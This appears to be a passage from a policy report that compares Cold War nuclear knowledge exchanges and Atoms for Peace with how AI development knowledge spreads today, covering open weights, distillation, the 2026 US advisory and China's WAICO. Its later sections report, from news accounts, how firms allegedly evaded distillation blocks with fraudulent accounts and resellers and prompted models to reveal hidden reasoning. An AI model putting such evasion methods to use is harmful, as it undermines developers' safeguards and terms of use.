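An information barrier places the detector and a computer behind a shield. The two governments agree in advance on a question, such as whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which would indicate weapons-grade material. The computer compares the measurement with that threshold and shows the inspector a yes or a no. Engineers demonstrated such a system at Los Alamos in 2000. It stored measurements only briefly, its shielding stopped stray electronic signals from carrying data in or out, and a separate monitor shut the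 system down if it detected tampering.

The filter on the cables in 1988 served the same purpose, but it still let the Americans receive a full measurement of the one quantity they needed. An information barrier withholds even the measurement, so the inspector has to trust the machine. The host fears that the machine records more than it displays, while the inspector fears that it shows a yes whatever is in the container. A yes also proves only what the machine tested. A low ratio shows that the plutonium is suitable for weapons, but not that it came out of a warhead. Inspectors could add tests of mass or shape, but each would disclose a little more.

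No government has used these techniques to verify a treaty. Paul White of Los Alamos told the roundtable that the results of the dismantlement work remain unused. Researchers have since proposed cryptographic methods with a similar aim for AI.

### Guarding nuclear material in China

The American programme with China, known as the Arms Control Exchange, was much smaller and more closely supervised. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) traces it to a State Department request of July 1994. Hecker, whose laboratory had lobbied for it, regards that request as the outcome of more than a decade of contact between scientists. From early on, an oversight group from six parts of the government, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, had to make sure that everything the laboratories did fitted American policy on China. The group allowed work on protecting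 and accounting for nuclear material, verification and monitoring, export controls, and energy and the environment.

A Chinese steering group began meeting its American counterpart in 1995, and workshops followed in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The main event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute in Beijing. The Americans supplied metal detectors, cameras, encrypted locks and a barcode system for tracking material. The Chinese supplied the building, the fences and instruments that identify nuclear material without opening its container. Chinese officials and managers could see how the parts work together, with gate guards, vault cameras and accounting records that would each expose a different kind of theft.

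In workshops before the demonstration, American specialists explained how to choose where in a storage site sensors, cameras and alarms would be most effective. Chinese engineers could then apply this method to their own sites without the Americans seeing where China kept its weapons material. However, the Americans had no way of knowing whether China protected the material any better afterwards. The partners planned to introduce the techniques at a working fuel plant, where the Americans could have seen them in use, but the exchange ended first.

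The Chinese set their own limits on the exchanges. In 1996 Sandia proposed a joint experiment to improve the seismic monitoring of nuclear tests. The Chinese institute thought to run the country's test site declined because it feared that the results would let Americans work out the yields of past Chinese tests. Foreign stations had recorded those explosions years earlier, and the experiment would have supplied the calibration needed to interpret the recordings accurately. The Soviet Union had accepted similar exposure in 1988 in return for the same access to the Nevada test site and progress on a treaty it wanted.

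### The Cox Report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October it widened the inquiry to espionage at the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had information on seven American warheads, including detailed information on the W-88, a modern submarine warhead. In its classified report, completed in January 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons.

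In March The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The exchange with China had ended by the time the newspaper admitted in a long note that "we fell short of our standards" in its coverage.

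Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) rejects the committee's suggestion that American and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting without control. It states that elaborate controls were in place from the beginning and calls the suspension a setback for arms control. Livermore took part in the exchange and had good reason to defend it, but its claim about the controls is supported by Hecker, who wanted more freedom for the scientists and complained at length about how tightly Washington supervised them.

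A stronger argument is that the informant came forward in 1995, before the exchange had held any workshops, so the exchange can hardly have been the source of the material on the W-88. The material could conceivably have leaked through the older contacts between scientists. Hecker also argues that Americans attribute too much of China's nuclear success to theft. China exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, after its break with Moscow and with no help from the United States. This is a fair reply to the general belief, but it doesn't establish how China learned about the W-88.

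Fifteen years later, the Harvard physicist Hui Zhang was still arguing for a restart, beginning with less sensitive work (Nextgov, *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*, 2014). Some cooperation resumed outside the weapons laboratories. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes technical work between Stanford and Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on nuclear terrorism. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American organisation concerned with nuclear threats, rivalry has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

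### Why the exchanges fared differently

As with the locks, personal acquaintance mattered little when the task was narrow. The scientists in the 1988 experiment had never worked together, but both leaders wanted it done. Acquaintance mattered more for WSSX, in which specialists had to judge during a conversation how close a question came to a secret. Americans who knew their Russian partners well could warn them, without describing their own solution, that a line of engineering would fail. Such a warning still gives away useful information, because it spares the recipient a failed attempt. An AI developer who told a rival which training methods did not work would help the rival in the same way.

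The exchange with China weakened even though the scientists knew each other. In 1990 the Chinese let a Los Alamos group visit their test site, but when they asked to see the Nevada site in return, in 1994, the Department of Energy refused. The US government then brought in other laboratories, China involved its civilian institutes, and Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons designers.

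A shared fear of thieves and terrorists made agreement easier. Much of the work with Russia and the main project with China were aimed at third parties, so neither government had to admit that it was protecting itself from the other. Cooperation was harder when it could reveal information about a state's arsenal, as with the modelling of dismantlement in Russia and the seismic experiment in China. The Joint Verification Experiment was an exception. Its whole purpose was to learn about the other side, but it was a single event with identical rights for both sides, and a treaty depended on it. For AI, this favours starting with theft and criminal misuse, and keeping mutual inspection for when the two governments already want a specific agreement.

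Here too, general methods, such as how to place alarms, were the easiest to share. When the work involved a specific weapon, the engineers looked for ways to avoid revealing secrets about it, such as filtering a signal or monitoring the weapon's container. They could do this because they knew which facts were secret. AI developers are less sure which details of their methods will turn out to be valuable, so they will find it harder to design an equivalent filter.

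An exchange could lose political support at home even when its security was good. The exchange with China was more closely supervised than the one with Russia but lasted half as long, and the scandal that ended it began with satellites and an informant's papers, not with the exchange itself. Its defenders could not easily clear it in public because much of the evidence about the alleged theft was secret. An AI exchange would be vulnerable in the same way. For example, the September 2026 accusations that Chinese firms had copied American models could end an unrelated programme on incident reporting.

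All these comparisons rest on three cases, and the United States was a party to each. Most of the accounts are in English and come from people who ran the exchanges and wanted them to continue. Hecker, for example, organised the roundtable on WSSX. Russian participants contributed to it, but Russia's security services did not, and there is no comparable Chinese testimony. No one can show what would have happened without the exchanges, and Russia might have protected its warheads on its own, more slowly. Its institutes also had a financial motive that AI laboratories in the United States and China lack. Yuri Barmakov, who directed one of the institutes, said that curiosity and money first drew his colleagues in, at a time when even a modest American contract was a great help.

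## Development knowledge in return for restraint: Atoms for Peace

Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953, the United States taught other countries to build and run nuclear reactors, and they promised in return not to use the help for weapons. This went much further than the exchanges between weapons laboratories, in which scientists mostly shared ways to guard and monitor what each country already had. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to pass on such help and to inspect what recipients did with it. In 1968 the same exchange became part of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sharing AI development knowledge with states that agree to stay away from the most dangerous systems would follow the same pattern.

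### What the suppliers gave

From 1946, American law kept nearly all nuclear knowledge secret, even from Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952. Congress relaxed the law in 1954. The United States then declassified many technical papers, trained foreign scientists in its laboratories, subsidised small research reactors abroad and supplied enriched uranium to fuel them. American companies later sold full-size power reactors. Canada, France and the Soviet Union also exported nuclear technology.

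Reactors of any size produce plutonium as a by-product in their uranium fuel. To get material for a bomb, a state must either extract that plutonium chemically ("reprocessing") or enrich uranium well beyond the few per cent that most power reactors need. The suppliers kept bomb designs secret and generally guarded enrichment as well. They shared reprocessing more freely, and Western scientists published much of its chemistry around the time of the 1955 Geneva conference.

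Recipients promised to use what they received peacefully, and most accepted inspections, known as safeguards. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) defines safeguards as measures to verify that nobody is misusing civilian facilities to pursue weapons or diverting nuclear material to undeclared uses. Inspectors compare an operator's records with the material they find, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Under the early agreements they usually checked only what the supplier had provided, so a state could build a second reactor and keep inspectors out of it.

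American officials expected that sharing nuclear technology would give them influence. A National Security Council report of December 1957 predicted that the American lead in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). Cold War politics mattered at least as much. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that suppliers tend to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies tend to help other democracies. It found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons guided suppliers' choices.

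### How the offer became Article IV

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that did not have it. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), many other states objected when they saw the draft. They opposed a permanent division between five nuclear powers and everyone else, and they wanted something in return. Some of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the text from the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968.

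Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Article III requires the states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. The IAEA also provides member states with training, equipment and visits from experts through its technical cooperation programme.

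Historians disagree about whether this was a bargain. According to Stafford and Trager, the historian Dane Swango holds that the United States was not committed in 1968 to helping states that renounced the bomb, and was willing to share technology with some states outside the treaty. Contributors to H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a forum for historians of international security, also reject the idea of a simple exchange of promises. Stafford and Trager respond that the promise of help was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up. Both accounts may be correct, since many governments could have signed because of the promised help even if Washington was not committed to providing it.

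The wording of Article IV partly supports the sceptics. It sets no quantities or deadlines, so a disappointed recipient would find it hard to prove that a supplier had broken it. It also does not distinguish between harmless and dangerous technology. Miller points out that the right to peaceful technology can cover enrichment and reprocessing plants, which a state can defend as civilian until shortly before it uses them for a bomb.

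### India's test

In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both peacefully but did not have to admit inspectors. Indian engineers, some of whom had trained in the United States, then built their own reprocessing plant with the help of the published chemistry. In May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS. It called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise.

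Foreign governments had deliberately provided India with a reactor, heavy water, open literature and trained people. India had combined these and added the missing steps itself, without any leaked secrets. It had never signed the non-proliferation treaty. Pakistan, by contrast, benefited from a leak. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of a European company that enriched uranium for power stations, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan.

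Suppliers responded by tightening their conditions. Several of them formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate export rules. From 1978 the United States exported only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The suppliers' group adopted the same rule in 1992, closing a gap that had been visible in the first agreements almost forty years earlier.

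### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

India's case shows that civilian nuclear help can lead to a bomb, but not how often it does. Researchers have tried to answer that by comparing many countries over many years. For each year, they record how much help a country had received, how rich it was, which rivals it faced and whether it then began a weapons programme. They then estimate whether countries that received more help were more likely to start a programme than otherwise similar countries.

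In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used the same collection of agreements and concluded that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that governments had considered innocuous, such as training nuclear scientists or providing research reactors. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of assistance, which earlier research had left out. They linked aid related to the fuel cycle, the processes for making and treating reactor fuel, to a higher likelihood of weapons activity, which, if correct, means the IAEA has contributed to some of the weapons programmes its inspections are meant to prevent.

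Suppliers did not choose recipients at random, as Fuhrmann's own work shows, and this is the main difficulty for these studies. If a state has a dangerous neighbour, a great power may give it reactors to strengthen it against that neighbour, and the state may want a bomb to protect itself from the same threat. Help and weapons would then appear together even if neither caused the other. Governments that have already decided to seek a bomb may also ask for civilian help as cover. Researchers can control for known rivalries and alliances, but a leader's private intentions are much harder to control for.

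Miller tested the narrower claim that programmes to generate nuclear electricity lead to weapons programmes. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor began a weapons programme in 0.17 per cent of years, compared with 0.25 per cent for countries without one. If reactors under construction are included, the comparison reverses, to 0.51 per cent for countries with a reactor and 0.20 per cent for those without. But richer and more industrial countries are more likely to build both reactors and bombs. After he adjusted for income and industrial capacity, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 40 per cent higher with an energy programme, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

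A 40 per cent increase would raise a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent to only about 0.3 per cent. There is also little evidence to go on. Judging by these percentages, countries started about fifteen weapons programmes in the whole period, so one doubtful case can change the result. When Miller dropped Iran, whose power reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began, most of the evidence for a link in his simplest comparison disappeared. He acknowledges that the rarity of such events limits what his tests can detect.

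His result also does not refute Fuhrmann's, because the two measured different things. Miller left out research reactors, and India took its plutonium from one. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including nuclear power agreements signed by more than twenty countries that never began building a power station. Miller rightly regards this as a weakness in a measure of energy programmes, but a country can send students abroad under such an agreement and keep their skills even if it never builds a power station. Someone deciding whether to share knowledge should probably worry more about the training than about the reactors, and Miller's figures provide little information about training.

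### What the conditions achieved

Miller argues that civilian nuclear programmes also restrain states. States buy equipment for them from foreign firms, so intelligence agencies have a chance to watch the purchases. The programmes also have visible sites, known staff and, usually, inspectors. A government that wants to build a bomb in secret may do better without a civilian programme. Israel and North Korea secretly built reactors for plutonium, and Iraq pursued enrichment largely unnoticed in the 1980s. American intelligence missed much of the Iraqi effort partly because it expected Iraq to need a large foreign reactor. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could not identify a weapons programme in Iraq.

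Dependence on suppliers also restrains states. Miller counts 31 countries with nuclear power programmes, but only twelve that make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. The others risk losing electricity if they provoke sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan pursued nuclear weapons while relying on American nuclear supplies, and stopped under American pressure. In the 1970s the United States also fully or partly blocked sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, or obtained stricter safeguards on them.

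Miller lists 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors by 2009 and never actively pursued a bomb. They include Japan, Finland and West Germany, all of which had reason to feel threatened. Several were under an ally's nuclear protection, so this does not prove that the bargain held them back. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was important in persuading Egypt not to build weapons and Ukraine to give up those left on its territory. They also cite the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons, who found that the prospect of help led some states to join the non-proliferation treaty after most suppliers required membership. Those states then had to admit inspectors they could otherwise have refused. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that civilian cooperation may "subtly but seriously hamper" weapons work in developing countries.

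The inspections have limits. Iraq had joined the treaty and was under safeguards, but it was able to pursue enrichment secretly at other sites because inspectors then concentrated on those a state had declared. Roberts warns in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that governments cannot count on the system to react quickly enough once a state diverts material. He adds that the agency has to promote nuclear power, prevent its military use and improve its safety, with no clear order of priority.

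Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he warned of a vast increase within a decade. About forty could build them. Nobody knows how many would have built them without the bargain, but the cases suggest that its results depended heavily on the conditions attached. India received a reactor without inspections and used it for a bomb, while South Korea and Taiwan received reactors on terms that gave the United States a way to stop them from building one.

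### INTELSAT and the rockets that stayed in Florida

With communications satellites, the United States could separate what it shared from what it kept. INTELSAT, an international consortium, began in 1964 with the United States and mainly allied countries, and later grew to more than 60 members. Each member helped pay for a shared satellite network and used it for telephone calls and television. The United States wanted influence in developing countries and lasting control of an industry it led. The American company Comsat managed the network and at first held about 60 per cent of the votes, a share that later negotiations reduced to 40 per cent.

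To use the satellites, a country needed a ground station with a large dish and the equipment to route signals. In seminars through the 1960s and 1970s, American and British engineers taught members how to build and run these stations. The seminars covered signal interference, staff training and which reference books to keep. Some operators complained that the lectures left no time for questions about their own stations. When more complex satellites arrived around 1980, members had to refit their antennas, and the teaching became more of a discussion, as one would expect from Ding's argument about nuclear safety devices.

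By 1979 even the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania had INTELSAT stations, but the United States kept control of the launch rockets, and every INTELSAT satellite was launched from Florida until 1983. Rockets that can launch satellites are closely related to missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and the United States restricted exports of key launch equipment.

This division worked because dishes and rockets require largely different engineering, so learning to point an antenna at a satellite brings no one closer to building a missile. A dish also gave its owner the full benefit of the service, so most members had no practical need for a rocket. The consortium could withdraw the service, because a dish is useless if the satellites stop transmitting to it. And large rocket launches are hard to conceal, so the United States did not need inspectors to see whether another country had started a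 space programme.

In 1972 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling China a satellite ground station because it would improve Chinese military communications. The United States also lost its control of launches. When France and West Germany wanted it to launch their communications satellite, Symphonie, the American government insisted that they not use the satellite commercially in competition with INTELSAT. This strengthened the French case for a European rocket, Ariane, which launched its first INTELSAT satellite in 1983. The United States could most easily hold back the central part of the technology while it had a long lead and nobody else could offer the same service.

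Nuclear suppliers later tried to make a similar separation. Under what American officials call the "Gold Standard", a country receives help with reactors but gives up the right to make its own fuel. The United Arab Emirates accepted these terms in 2009 and Taiwan did so later, though Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, notes that the State Department soon played down the term. A buyer who dislikes strict terms can try another supplier. New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* gives the usual American reply that an agreement with the United States at least brings better conditions than one with a competitor. Even the Gold Standard separates the technology less cleanly than INTELSAT did, because a country whose fuel is cut off still has the plutonium in its used fuel rods and the engineers it has trained.

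### Does AI have a civilian part to give away?

Those who think so can point to benefit sharing. A foreign company could host a model that a country's schools and hospitals use over the internet, without handing over the weights or training method, much as INTELSAT members used satellites they could not launch. The provider could also end the service if the country broke its promises. States could share more of specialised systems. A model that forecasts the weather or reads X-rays has few dangerous uses, so its developers could hand over all of it, including the data and training code. Advanced chips might then play the role that reactor fuel did, as a supply that recipients continue to need and suppliers can cut off.

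The opposing answer starts from the fact that the most valuable models are general. A model that repairs a hospital's software can also look for weaknesses in it, and no inspector could tell from the weights how it will be used. Uranium for most power stations differs measurably from uranium for bombs, but AI has no similar threshold between civilian and military use. Development knowledge is even harder to divide. An engineer who has learned to keep a large training run stable can use that skill on any model, just as India's engineers could use their training for civilian or military work. Access over the internet is also less secure than a satellite link, because customers can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, while people who make calls through a satellite learn nothing about rockets.

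The boundary would also move over time, because the later uses of AI methods are hard to foresee, as with safety research. Ground stations, by contrast, never became launchers as they improved. A treaty that listed permitted knowledge would need frequent revision, and a state could not take back what it had already taught.

The case for separation is much stronger for access than for know-how. A leader could offer hosted models and specialised systems on terms like INTELSAT's, and many countries without AI industries might accept. China would have less reason to, since it already builds capable models and would see dependence on an American service as a danger, as France did with American rockets. It would be more interested in development knowledge, which a leader cannot safely divide. Stafford and Trager nevertheless argue, from a mathematical model, that a deal exchanging such knowledge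 for restraint might hold between rivals, because the follower could resume the race if the leader stopped sharing. The leader would then have to accept from the start that its help keeps a competitor close behind.

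## How AI development knowledge crosses borders today

A deal that trades development knowledge for restraint depends on the leading state being able to decide who receives that knowledge. AI companies control only part of what they know. They publish some of it, researchers take some to new jobs, and competitors can extract some from models that anyone may use over the internet. Most of this happens without an agreement between governments. Governments themselves mainly offer other states training courses and access to finished systems.

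### What a developer needs to know

A model's architecture is the plan of its calculations, such as the number of layers and how they pass information on. It is the easiest part of development knowledge to find in print. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design that nearly all language models build on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets its architecture, because the weights are useless without it. Companies that keep their weights closed have become more secretive. In 2023, OpenAI left the architecture, data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

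Developers reveal least about their training data. Even companies that release their models' weights rarely publish the text they trained on or explain exactly how they chose it. Finding a good selection takes long experimentation, and a full list could expose a company to copyright claims.

Companies publish the main ideas of their training methods more often than the exact settings. Training a large model also takes skill in keeping thousands of chips working on one run for weeks and noticing early when the run is going wrong. Much of this skill is hard to write down, so a company that lacks it tries to hire people who have done the work.

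The weights are the product of all this knowledge, and a recipient can use them without understanding how they were made. A hospital can run a downloaded model and adapt it to its own records, but its engineers will not learn from this how to build a comparable model from scratch. A state that receives only weights gains one capability, but not the methods and practice it would need to keep producing new ones.

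### Open publication and open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and a paper on how it had trained the model, but not the training data. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek relied mainly on rewarding answers that a computer could check, so it needed few human examples of good reasoning. The paper also told competitors everywhere about two approaches that had failed. American weapons scientists had shared that kind of warning only with Russian partners they knew well.

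A company that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who receives them or take them back. It can attach licence terms, but these are hard to enforce against someone who runs the model in private. Recipients can measure the model's performance themselves instead of relying on the company's claims. They cannot easily rule out a backdoor, because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's behaviour from its weights.

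The United States now also gets AI capabilities from China through open-weight models. Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have gained American users, some of whom see them as cheaper and more efficient than American frontier models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, and developers can train models to do well on well-known benchmarks, so the lag in everyday work may be longer. Even if the lag were about six months, a government that offered this year's capabilities in return for a ten-year promise would be offering something its partner could soon get for free from open-weight models.

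### Researchers who move

MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, traced the careers of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022. Of those in the most accomplished fifth who worked in the United States, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The figures are several years old and do not show how many people later went home, but they indicate that the two countries' research communities overlapped heavily when companies were developing today's methods.

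But China no longer depends on returning emigrants. In 2025, Zegart and Johnson of Stanford University examined about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. An American ban on Chinese students would have kept very little from that group.

Companies can more easily stop employees from taking documents than from using what they have learned. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The files covered the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. Even without copying any files, an engineer could have described from memory which arrangements worked.

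### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a competitor learn from a model whose weights it has never seen. DeepSeek used its own R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained several smaller open-weight models on them. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same starting model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek instead gave it a long course of reward-based training. Copying the stronger model was cheaper and more effective than repeating the work that had made it strong. But distillation does not reveal how the stronger model was trained, so a company that wants to surpass that model still has to find its own method.

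Early in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported that Chinese firms had distilled their models without permission. Anthropic's report was the most detailed, according to Toner's (2026) testimony to the US Senate. It attributed over 16 million interactions, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That averages fewer than 700 interactions per account, which a busy programmer might easily reach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press (2026) that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests would be like looking for needles in an enormous haystack.

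According to a Bloomberg report that Fudan University recounts, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google responded by beginning to exchange information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft to advance safety research. The companies are competitors and keep their methods secret from each other, but they shared what they knew about this common threat.

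### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency took up the companies' complaint in a formal advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports allegations that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns against models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Moonshot allegedly drew millions of exchanges from Anthropic and OpenAI models for its Kimi series, and Z.ai allegedly drew billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The agencies said the firms hid their requests by using fraudulent accounts and sending traffic through resellers that removed identifying details, and that their systems switched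 to another route when a company blocked one. In some prompts, the firms asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given. Companies often hide that reasoning because it is better training material than the answer alone.

Rozen and Vicens (2026) reported in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* that US agencies said the copying cut research costs and strengthened Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

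China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry. It said companies around the world, including American ones, commonly use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and said the two countries should cooperate more. None of the six firms answered requests for comment.

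The two governments agree on more than their language suggests. The American agencies also accept distillation as a valid training method, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. They object that Chinese firms evaded restrictions, violated AI companies' terms of use and extracted functions that those companies had not offered for sale. The evidence comes mostly from the AI companies' own records of accounts and requests, which outsiders cannot examine, and the companies have a commercial interest in the result. The accusations are detailed enough to make outright invention unlikely, but they do not establish how much copying contributed to each Chinese model.

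The agencies made a much bolder claim on that question, that distillation is the core of how these firms build models and not just a supplement. Just Security similarly argues that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. The agencies pointed out that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it obtained by distillation. This point is weaker than it sounds, because DeepSeek had presented the figure as the cost of a final training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. It had also published enough of its methods for outsiders to judge that its engineers had made real advances. Distillation and good engineering probably both contributed, but nobody outside the firms can measure how much each did.

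The dispute could also make it harder for states to share knowledge under agreements. The agencies advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers to customers they suspect of distilling, while informing legitimate researchers. A foreign scientist testing an American model over the internet would then need to know that the company considered her legitimate to be sure that her results described the model other customers use.

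### What China offers other states

China presents itself as the country that wants to share AI knowledge. In July 2025 it published an action plan on global AI governance that called for open-source cooperation across borders and for helping developing countries with infrastructure and training. CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation on the same day.

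On 16 July 2026, 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*, in The Business Times, notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed. By November the number of founding members had risen to 38 and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

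The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Russia accepted it in November, and Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date it entered into force. But the article gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so the writer may have confused the two. Members had already held a first summit in Beijing.

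Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has analysed the text of the WAICO agreement, which covers only civilian AI. Members are to cooperate on training and science, encourage an open-source ecosystem, align technical standards and build a platform that matches countries' needs with what others can supply. These aims do not oblige China to hand over any particular method or model. Membership is open to all states, with no stated criteria. WAICO therefore lacks the central feature of the nuclear bargain, in which recipients accepted limits and inspections in return for help. China may gain influence and customers through WAICO, but members do not promise to stay away from dangerous systems.

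The most specific offer so far is President Xi Jinping's pledge of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if every place went to the other 37 founding members, each would receive about 27 a year. That could give a small country its first group of competent AI engineers, but not the teams and computing power needed for a frontier model. A short course also cannot teach much of the tacit skill that comes from working on a large training run.

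At least one member, Iran, wants more than courses. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian foreign ministry official asked for all countries to have affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. China would find computing power harder to give away than model weights because it is short of advanced chips.

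### The American export programme and the options for sharing benefits

The United States offers other countries complete AI systems. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme in which groups of American companies propose packages for export. Each package combines chips and data-centre equipment with models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The order's stated aims are to spread American technology and reduce dependence on adversaries' systems. The buyer gets a working product and people who can operate it, but the supplier can withhold the training methods and often the model weights.

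*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways to share the benefits of AI. A state can share the resources for developing AI, such as computing power, data and skills, give access to AI systems, or share the money made from them. China shares resources through its courses and access through its open-weight models. The American packages provide access, and some resources when they include chips. Neither country has built its programme around sharing profits.

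A supplier can cut off hosted services and chips, as it could reactor fuel, but it cannot take back model weights or skills once it has shared them. Money is the safest thing to offer because it does not transfer knowledge of how to build a model, though a recipient could spend it on developing one. A poor country that wants better schools may be content with cheap access to AI. Other countries may fear dependence on a foreign government, which Dennis and co-authors treat as a separate motive. Skills and weights are worth more to these countries because the supplier cannot withdraw them.

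### What export law leaves free to promise

American law makes it easier to publish knowledge about AI development than to share it privately. The Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with possible military uses, do not apply to information its owner has made public without restrictions. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and have not agreed to keep confidential. A university may therefore post a new training method online even if a Chinese military laboratory is certain to read it.

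Whether sharing unpublished knowledge requires a licence depends on the subject and the recipient. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The controls on China focus on advanced chips and the technology for making them. Know-how for training ordinary language models is mostly not on the list of specially controlled technologies, but sharing it still requires a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of restricted organisations. The department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025. An American company would therefore need a licence to send Z.ai an unpublished training manual, but it could lawfully publish the same manual for anyone to read, including Z.ai.

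The US government briefly planned to treat model weights in a similar way. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, while exempting open ones. That May, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

These laws restrict a government making a treaty less than they restrict a company, since the government also grants the export licences. It could promise joint conferences, courses based on open models and access to hosted systems with little legal difficulty, and it could license a particular private exchange with a listed firm. Promising to share its companies' recipes would be much harder. An export licence allows a company to share its knowledge but does not require it to, so the government would have to buy the knowledge or pass a law compelling companies to disclose it.

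### Is there still anything to withhold?

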